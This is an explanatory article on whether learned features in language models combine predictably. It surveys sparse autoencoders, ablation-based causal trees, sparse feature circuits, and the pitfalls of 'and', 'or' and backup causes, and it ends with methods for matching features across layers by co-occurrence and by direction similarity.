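# Do features in language models combine predictably? Measuring feature composition across layers and predicting output from feature activations

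## What it means for features to combine predictably

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its computation into pieces a person can understand. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the most common piece is now the feature, a learned unit of the model's internal activity that ideally stands for one thing, such as apostrophes or Polish surnames. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained tools with up to 30 million features on a single commercial model. Around a hundred of these features are active on any one token, and what the model does next depends on all of them, so labeling each feature helps only to the extent that someone can work out what the features do together.

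### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard account of how they work.

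Every token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, equal at any depth to the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. With h(l) for the residual stream after layer l,

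h(l) = h(l−1) + A(l) + M(l)

where A(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and M(l) the output of its MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, applies a linear transformation to the residual stream at each of them, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the residual stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neuron activations. A simple non-linear function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

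After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a matrix U to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the total, so that the results sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this calculation as p = softmax(U · norm(h)), where h is the residual stream after the final layer.

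Every component of a transformer writes to the residual stream by adding to it. Ferrando and colleagues show that, if the scaling factor of the last normalisation is held fixed, the logits split into a sum of direct contributions, one from each component. It is therefore reasonable to start by hoping that features simply add up, but each component's contribution is itself a non-linear function of what earlier components wrote.

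### From neurons to learned features

Single neurons are often poor units for explaining a language model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. This works as long as few of those things are present at once.

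Bricken and colleagues also explain why neurons could have several meanings even without superposition. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the token with certainty in A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats neurons with several meanings as widespread, although other researchers now claim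 that most neurons have one.

The best-known alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild one layer's activations as a sum of a few active features. Let x be the activation vector at some place in the model, for instance the residual stream after a given layer. The SAE first encodes x as a long list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

and then decodes the list as a weighted sum of directions,

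x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this token and dᵢ is its direction, a vector that stays the same for every input. Training chooses the matrix W, the constants b and c and the directions so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that most feature activations are zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the basic form; later variants change the activation function, the network structure or the penalty. An SAE normally has many more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. The one that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

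This objective doesn't refer to meaning or to what the model later does with x. Researchers label the features afterwards, typically by reading the passages on which each one is most active. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the features fail to reconstruct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this error has structure, since a linear function of x predicts much of its direction and size. The error may therefore contain information that the model uses but no feature describes.

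### Other tools, and a measure of what they miss

As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a transcoder has the same form as an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore stand in for a step of computation. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

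A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. Information that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature with a direction for each layer, whereas ten separate SAEs would each have their own copy.

Ablation means removing a feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and observing what changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that ablating a feature that is active on apostrophes mainly lowered the logit for a following "s".

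Steering means adding or amplifying a feature's direction to change the model's behaviour. It can also mean subtracting the direction. One test in Karvonen and colleagues' suite sets biology-related features to negative values wherever they are active, to suppress the model's knowledge of biology.

Loss recovered expresses how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the features' reconstruction replaces the original activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula,

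loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_original)

where each L is a cross-entropy loss: L_original for the untouched model, L_recon with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero with the activations set to zero, so that 1 matches the original model and 0 matches complete removal.

High scores on this scale can mislead, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million features. Sharkey and colleagues cite the same work as showing that, with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The raw increase in loss is often more informative. Across the nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard SAE reconstructions raised the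 loss by between 0.080 (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.238 (Pythia-6.9B). These increases lower the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by roughly 8% and 21%, respectively.

Errors also build up when researchers replace several layers together. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which is a harder test than ordinary text.

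### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who asks whether features combine predictably could mean any of the following:

1. Composition across layers: can a later feature be computed from earlier ones?
2. Additivity: is the joint effect of several features equal to the sum of their separate effects?
3. Output prediction: given the context and the active features, can someone say what the model will output?

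To see how these differ, suppose a unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the text has just given the full name of an organisation, b is 1 if a bracket has just opened, and each is otherwise 0. The unit could signal that an acronym is likely to come next.

| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a unit computes the logical "and" of two inputs, a and b. Starting with both off, switching on either one alone changes nothing, while switching on both raises the output by 1. The separate effects sum to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so additivity fails completely. But the rule is simple, and anyone who knows a and b can predict the output exactly, so the unit is predictable in terms of both composition across layers and output prediction.

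How additivity fails depends on the starting point. If both inputs start on, ablating either one lowers the output by 1, and so does ablating both. The separate effects then sum to 2 and overstate the joint effect, whereas they understate it when both inputs start off. A third method is to fit an additive rule to all four input combinations. The best fit is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which leaves one third of the variance unexplained if the combinations are equally common. All of these numbers are correct, but a report that two features interact strongly or weakly means little without the starting point and the range of cases.

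Feature effects can also be additive without making the output predictable. Suppose an output equals a + b + e, where a and b are labelled features and e is reconstruction error. The effects of a and b add perfectly on every input, but if e varies far more than a and b do, knowing both features helps very little in predicting the output. Evidence for one property is therefore not evidence for the other.

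### What a linear decoder guarantees

Because the formula for x̂ is a sum, the SAE guarantees some additivity, but it does not settle the whole question. Ablating feature i changes the reconstruction by −fᵢdᵢ whatever else is active, and ablating i and j together changes it by −fᵢdᵢ − fⱼdⱼ. The same holds for the edited activation that goes back into the model, provided the experimenter leaves e unchanged and does not rerun the encoder.

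Later computation can make features reinforce or suppress each other, so their effects on behaviour are not guaranteed to add, as Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) note in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They prove that the effects do add if, over the activations in the test, everything between the edited activation and the measured behaviour is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Their additivity residual measures how far a model departs from additive effects. A transformer is not affine, because its MLP layers contain a non-linear function, its attention weights depend on the residual stream through a softmax, and its normalisation divides by a quantity that every feature influences.

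Whether two features appear to interact can depend on what is measured. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, and two features each raise its logit by 2 while leaving all other logits alone. Together they raise it by 4, so their effects on the logit are additive. In probabilities, however, there is a large interaction. Either feature alone takes the token from 1% to about 6.9%, a gain of 5.9 points, while both together take it to about 35.5%, a gain of 34.5 points, which is nearly three times the sum of the separate gains.

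Ameisen and colleagues recover some linearity by replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features and, for a single prompt, freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the model computed. The contributions of earlier features to a later feature's input then add up, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output for that prompt. The later feature still has an activation threshold, as in the "and" unit, where a + b − 1 is a sum but the ReLU applied to it breaks additivity. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the token it came from.

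### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried to answer the three questions with evidence that is statistical, causal, read from the weights, or predictive.

Researchers can gather statistical evidence by recording which features are active on which tokens over a large body of text. If a feature in layer 9 is active almost only when two particular features in layer 8 are, that is a reason to suspect the two produce it. This method takes little compute and covers many inputs, but it cannot distinguish that case from one where all three features have a common cause. For example, features in neighbouring layers often respond to the same word.

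Researchers gather causal evidence by ablating or steering a feature and observing a later feature or the output. This establishes that the change made a difference on the input they tested, but Dunefsky and colleagues show that it may imply little about other inputs. Suppose ablating a feature for Polish surnames switches off a later feature in one text. That result doesn't rule out that a feature for English surnames switches on the same later feature in another text, or that in some texts the Polish surname feature is active while the later one is not.

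Dunefsky and colleagues prefer, where possible, to read connections from the weights. In their transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (direction the earlier feature writes · direction the later feature reads)

The second factor is a dot product of two fixed vectors, so it is the same for every input, and only the first factor depends on the text. Applying the same method to the token table revealed the role of one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small without any example passages. The tokens with the strongest direct connection to it were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". However, a connection in the weights may never matter in practice. Many features share a limited number of dimensions, so even unrelated pairs have dot products above zero, and Ameisen and colleagues found that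 such input-independent weights were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt.

To obtain predictive evidence, researchers fit or state a rule on some cases and then check it on cases that played no part in making the rule. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network includes using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The most demanding version is the output prediction test, which several researchers have proposed in some form, where the predictor sees only the context and the active features. A good score can be misleading because the context alone may make the output easy to guess. Most people could guess the word after "Barack" without a list of features, for example. Researchers therefore also need the same predictor's score from the context alone to tell whether the features helped.

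## Finding a feature's causes by removing earlier features

One of the earliest methods for tracing a learned feature back to its causes, from 2023, removes earlier features one at a time and measures how much the later feature's activation drops. The method is now mostly of historical interest because later tools estimate the effects of many features at once. But most of those tools still score each feature separately, so they have the same problem as single removals.

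### One removal at a time

Logan Riggs (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, applies this procedure to a layer-5 feature, using SAEs on the residual stream. He takes 20 texts on which the feature is active, with an average activation of about 10. He then ablates each layer-4 feature in turn to find which ones lower the layer-5 feature most when removed. In his example, a feature for "acronyms after (" was affected by ablating a layer-4 feature for acronyms and by ablating one for the opening bracket, as one would expect if the model builds the later feature from the two earlier ones.

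Riggs gives no sizes for these effects, so we can't tell from the example whether each cause is necessary or only helpful. He also suggests that we might be able to work out from the weights alone how the earlier features combine, for example as 0.5 times the acronym feature plus 2.3 times the bracket feature (the numbers are only illustrative). A sum like this would still need a threshold, as in the "and" unit of the previous section. With both inputs at strength 1, the threshold would have to lie between 2.3 (a bracket alone) and 2.8 (a bracket with an acronym).

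Cunningham and colleagues, with Riggs as a co-author, ran the procedure backwards through several layers. Their target was a feature in layer 5, the last layer of the small open model Pythia-70M, that is active inside brackets and promotes a closing one. When they multiplied its direction by the output matrix U, the top tokens were all variants of the closing bracket. They proceeded as follows:

1. Find the target's highest activation M over the dataset, and sample 20 contexts in which its activation lies between M/2 and M.
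2. Rerun the model on these contexts once for each feature in the previous layer, with that feature ablated.
3. Sort the previous layer's features by how much their removal lowered the target.
4. Treat the features with a large effect as new targets, and repeat one layer further back.

The result is a causal tree, in which thicker edges mark larger drops. The earlier layers contain features for things that often come before a closing bracket, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. The tree is reasonable evidence that these features matter to the target on the sampled texts, but, as with other ablation results, it implies little about other texts. Because the target is strongly active in every sampled text, the tree also doesn't establish when the earlier features are enough to activate it.

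Many edges in the tree also connect features with similar meanings and directions. Riggs likewise found that the main cause of a feature was often the same feature one layer earlier, since the residual stream carries information forward. Such an edge is real, but it shows a feature persisting rather than features combining. The tree also leaves out whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct, which was a lot in this case. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47.

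### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) start from a behaviour of the model and look for all the features that produce it and the connections between them. They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers. Gemma-2-2B has separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. Each SAE has 16,384 features, for a total of about 1.3 million. Running the model once per feature on every prompt would take a great deal of compute.

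Their main test case is subject-verb agreement. They pair prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, for example "The teacher" and "The teachers", and define a number m that measures the model's preference between two verb forms:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

Call the original prompt x_clean and its partner x_patch. The indirect effect of a feature a is the change in m when the model runs on the original prompt but the feature takes the value it has on the partner:

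IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" marks an intervention in which the researcher sets the feature's value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If m is −2.0 on "The teacher" and −1.4 after the swap, the feature's indirect effect is 0.6. A feature that responds equally to singular and plural nouns has the same value on both prompts, so its effect is zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The choice of prompts therefore determines which features the method can find. For data without natural pairs, Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero instead.

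To avoid a separate run for each feature, they estimate the effect from a gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes as the feature changes:

IE ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate is exact if m is a linear function of a, but it can be badly wrong if m has levelled off. Suppose m equals a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and the swap changes a from 4 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at a = 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

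Marks and colleagues reduce this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. In the example, three of the ten points (0, 0.4 and 0.8) lie on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is −1.2. They compared the estimated effects with the exact ones on 30 prompts. Estimates from a single gradient were generally good but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, and averaging improved them considerably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, still advises treating features with large attribution scores as candidates to check by patching or ablation.

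Reconstruction error gets a node of its own in these circuits. With the error kept in, the model computes what it did before, and the researchers can estimate how much of m depends on parts that no feature describes. Connections get scores too. The score for an edge from a feature u to a later node d estimates how far changing u would shift m through d alone, if everything between them kept its original value:

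edge ≈ (gradient of m with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

Marks and colleagues average the scores over prompts and keep the nodes and edges whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. These nodes and edges form the sparse feature circuit. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are similar, but each describes a single prompt.

### Testing a circuit for faithfulness and completeness

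A list of high-scoring features could still be a poor account of the behaviour, so Marks and colleagues test the whole circuit on prompts they did not use to find it. Let m(C) be the average of m when every node outside the circuit C takes its average value over the dataset. Let m(M) be the average for the full model and m(∅) the average when all nodes take their average values. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

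so that 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the model. If the model prefers the correct verb by 3.0, the fully averaged model by 0.5 and the circuit by 1.0, faithfulness is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The completeness test applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. Here the ideal is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
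|---|---|---|
| Circuit nodes that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit the researchers interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The upper two rows cover four sentence types, and the lower two cover one of them, agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have"). In the completeness test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

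These are good results for features, but the comparison with neurons makes them look better than they are, because an error node is a whole vector and may carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream made the circuits' performance collapse, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers had less effect. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words.

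In the interpreted circuits, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry number information to the clause's last word, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its number. In both models, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have") shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit, which suggests a general mechanism. But the researchers kept these circuits small enough to label every node, and at a faithfulness of 0.21, the circuits account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

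### Where single removals mislead

Both the causal tree and the feature circuit rank causes by what happens when one of them changes and the others stay as they are. Suppose a later feature has an activation of 10, and two earlier features, A and B, are both active. The drops after ablation depend on how A and B combine:

| How A and B produce the 10 | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two drops | Remove both |
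|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: A supplies 6 and B supplies 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| "And": the later feature needs both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| "Or": either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup: A supplies 10; without A, B supplies 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Riggs's acronym feature is plausibly an "and". If so, the separate drops add up to more than the joint effect, as they did for the "and" unit in the previous section. This is a minor problem, because both causes still appear in the tree.

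An "or" is worse because, when both causes are present, removing one at a time misses both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time finds no cause. His example for a language model is a unit that predicts country names and has two inputs, one for geographical terms and one for political terms. On a narrow set of texts that contain both kinds of terms, removing either input may change very little.

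This happens only when the alternatives are active together. If 5 of 20 sampled texts contain a date in brackets and another 5 contain an acronym, each feature is the only cause in its own texts. Removing it lowers the target by 10 in those texts, or by 2.5 on average over all 20, so both features appear in the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues' tree could therefore show some alternative causes of a closing bracket but miss others that tend to occur together.

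A backup is a second cause that acts only when the first is gone. Researchers have seen this in attention heads. When they ablate a head that copies the right name into the answer, other heads partly replace its effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the lost effect, which is the source of the 7 in the table. Removing the main cause therefore shows only about 0.3 of its true effect, and the backup's effect can be detected only after the main cause has been removed.

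Gradients have the same problem. Suppose the later feature is 10 × min(a + b, 1) for the "or" and 10 × max(a + b − 1, 0) for the "and", with a and b both equal to 1. The gradient of the "or" is then zero with respect to each input, so both inputs score 0, while each input of the "and" scores the full 10. If a and b move towards zero together, integrated gradients give each input of the "or" about 5, because the gradient is 10 along half of the path. However, the inputs of the "and" also get about 5 each. The scores now add up to the feature's activation of 10 in both cases, but they no longer distinguish a feature that needs both causes from one that needs only one of them.

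Chaining the edges of a tree introduces another error, because removing the first feature in a chain may not change the last. Suppose A has an activation of 3, B always copies A, and C = 5 + B − A, which equals 5. Removing A switches off B, and removing B lowers C to 2, so a tree built layer by layer contains the path from A to B to C. But removing A leaves C at 5, since its two effects on C cancel. Mueller argues that dependence usually won't carry along such chains in neural networks unless everything A contributes to C must pass through B. Each edge is therefore best read as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

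Tests of a whole circuit catch some of these errors, but no single test catches all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy circuit that adds an "and" of two inputs to an "or" of two others, so the output is 2 when all four inputs are on.

- A circuit with both inputs of the "and" but only one of the "or" still produces 2, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. The input it misses can produce 1 alone, so the completeness score is 0.5 instead of 0.
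- A circuit with both inputs of the "or" but only one of the "and" produces 1, for a faithfulness of 0.5. What it leaves out produces nothing, so its completeness score is a perfect 0.

The finding that ablating a few nodes eliminates subject-verb agreement is strong evidence that those nodes are necessary for it. It doesn't show that they are the only causes, because when a behavior needs several inputs at once, removing one has the same effect as removing them all.

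It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous "or" causes, as opposed to backups, in a large language model. He expected joint causes to be additive more often than redundant. Additive causes can be found by removing one feature at a time, because each removal has a visible effect.

### Restoring features and removing them in sets

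Part of the remedy is to run the experiment in the other direction, starting from the partner prompt, where A and B are both off, and restoring one of them to its value on the original prompt. In the additive case, restoring A alone raises the later feature by 6. In the "and" case, the later feature rises by 0 because B is still off, and in the "or" case it rises by the full 10. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between the two directions deliberately, since removal tests whether a component is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient.

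Restoration can also miss causes that are sufficient only in combination. In a made-up example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the answer back, because that output already reflects everything the neuron received on the original prompt. Restoring only the head's output or only the word "Peace" is not enough, so the experiment finds the neuron but misses both of its causes.

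Chen and colleagues tested edges both by removing them and by restoring them, then compared the results. An edge that matters only under removal belongs to an "and", one that matters only under restoration belongs to an "or", and one that matters under both is additive. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed either one or two edges into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. For "and" edges, removing two changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For "or" edges, removing one changed them little. For additive edges, removing two changed them clearly more than removing one.

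The "and" edges tended to come from components with different functions, and the "or" edges almost always came from components with the same function. Additive edges contributed considerably more to the output than either other kind. This fits Mueller's expectation, although the relative numbers of the three kinds depended heavily on which search method Chen and colleagues used, so they are not a property of GPT-2 alone.

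Another limit is that the units were attention heads and MLP layers, not learned features. The sorting also assumes that the two search directions return about the same number of edges, and it mislabels additive edges when they don't. The combined circuits were more complete than those from removal alone but no more faithful, which is why Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as largely theoretical. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the combined method.

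An "or" also makes the search's result unstable, because the search can keep either input and discard the other. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, circuits found by removal alone varied more between random seeds than circuits from the combined method. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is still unknown whether circuits made of learned features vary in the same way.

Mueller suggests injecting a high activation where a feature is absent, as well as ablating the feature where it is present. He also re-examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists from Marks and colleagues. In that circuit, a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence" had no incoming edges, because the method kept only nodes with a large enough effect on the output. Mueller reran the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output. He found features for particular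 numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. He also found features for numbers inside a particular citation format, which probably reflect the texts he used more than the way the model counts.

The remedy also involves removing several features at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports tests of this kind on tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one case, ablating nine selected features together at the last position of the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, ablating nine others with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials. The control is needed because removing any nine active features might lower accuracy somewhat.

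Marks and colleagues used feature labels to decide what to remove. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so the classifier came to rely on gender. They examined the 67 features in its circuit in Pythia-70M, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating random features had almost no effect.

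Labels that people gave to features separately thus roughly predicted the effect of removing those features together. The result was more mixed in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating 43 features lowered the match with gender to 51.5% but raised accuracy on profession only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier's final layer, still on the biased biographies, then raised accuracy on profession to 95.0%, so the ablation had apparently disrupted useful information along with the gender cues.

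Removing a set of features shows their total effect but not how each feature contributes to it. Finding that out requires comparing the set with its subsets. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) does this for pairs and triplets of features in a biological model. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the set. The 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 3,655 pairs and about 8 × 10²⁵ subsets, so testing every subset is infeasible even for a circuit that explains only a fifth of the behaviour.

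## Matching features between layers by similarity and co-occurrence

Matching methods avoid most of the computation that ablation requires by comparing features in different layers directly, either by when they are active or by the directions they write. This makes it feasible to cover a whole model instead of one behaviour. For instance, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, scored all of the about 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. However, a match shows only that two features are similar, and it takes further evidence to show that one helps produce the other.

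### Features that are active together

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features each on the residual stream at 12 layers. They compared every feature with every feature in the next layer on four measures. One is the Pearson correlation between the two activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. The other three count tokens, and treat a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its maximum:

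sufficiency = (tokens with both active) / (tokens with the earlier feature active)

necessity = (tokens with both active) / (tokens with the later feature active)

Jaccard similarity = (tokens with both active) / (tokens with at least one active)

Suppose the earlier feature is active on 1,000 tokens, the later one on 400, and both on 380. Necessity is then 0.95, but sufficiency is only 0.38. We would expect this pattern if the later feature is a narrower version of the earlier one.

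Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. For example, features for the word "panic" in layers 0 to 5 each have a counterpart in the next layer with a correlation between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features at each layer have no counterpart that meets the 0.95 threshold, and in later layers this share rises to 80%.

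That turnover depends heavily on the threshold. A layer-8 feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer-9 feature for phone numbers, below the threshold of 0.95. Unless they have closer matches elsewhere, the method counts the first as disappearing and the second as appearing, although the second looks like a refinement of the first. The researchers chose the threshold by judging whether pairs of labels meant the same thing, but GPT-3.5 wrote the labels and often got them wrong. They looked for the missing features in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, so they suspect that many split or merge.

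To look for larger structures, Balcells and colleagues ran algorithms that find groups of closely connected nodes in a network. Some groups were simple chains like the one for "panic". Others showed specialisation. For example, a layer-2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court. They describe how these features differ but offer no theory of how the model narrows the meaning.

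### Near-Boolean combinations

The result closest to composition concerns later features with exactly two strong matches in the previous layer. Balcells and colleagues describe such a feature as resembling an "and" of its two matches when both had a necessity of at least 0.999, and an "or" when both had a sufficiency of at least 0.999.

| Resembles | Earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
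| "And" | Baltic locations; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| "And" | Animals, especially sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| "Or" | Organisations with "Life" in their name; terms such as "MetLife" and "Half-Life" | "Life" |
| "Or" | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | "Currently" |

These measures test only half of each rule. High necessity means that when the later feature is active, both earlier ones almost always are too. An "and" rule also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which necessity doesn't test. If the two earlier features were active together on 1,000 tokens, and the later one on only 100 of those and nowhere else, necessity would be 1 for both, but the "and" rule would wrongly predict the later feature on the other 900. For the "or" rule, sufficiency can be high even if the later feature is also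 active on many tokens where neither earlier feature is.

Counting how often the later feature is active for each of the four on/off combinations of the two earlier features would easily close this gap. But even a perfect score wouldn't show which earlier features cause the later one to activate. For example, the word "Estonia" could activate all three features in the first row of the table even if the later feature depends on only one of the earlier two.

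### Features that write in similar directions

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match features using only the weights of the SAEs. Let d be the direction of a feature in the residual stream after a layer, scaled to length 1. They compare it with the directions of all the features at an earlier place P and keep the best match:

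s(P) = the largest value of d · dₖ over all features k at P

Since all the directions have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The three places are the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The scores suggest where the feature came from:

| Match in the earlier residual stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
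|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Existed before, and the layer modified it |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement, because what counts as a high or low score differs from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, a layer-7 feature for particle physics scores 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, and 0.30 with an earlier feature for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues classify it as modified, though someone else could reasonably call it new.

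They checked the scores against activations on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For each active feature, they recorded which of its three best matches were also active on that token. The most common result was that none were. After layer 18 (of 26), fewer features had an active match only in the MLP output and more had one only in the residual stream, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. Matches in the attention output were rare, possibly because the researchers' own attention SAEs were poor. Such matches were much more common in a Llama model with publicly released SAEs. The same feature could have different active matches on different tokens, so assigning each feature a single origin is a simplification.

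This result and the finding that 80% of features turn over in the later layers of GPT-2 small don't refute each other, despite their apparent conflict, because they come from different models and rely on very different criteria. Balcells and colleagues require almost proportional activations, whereas here the best-matching feature only has to be active.

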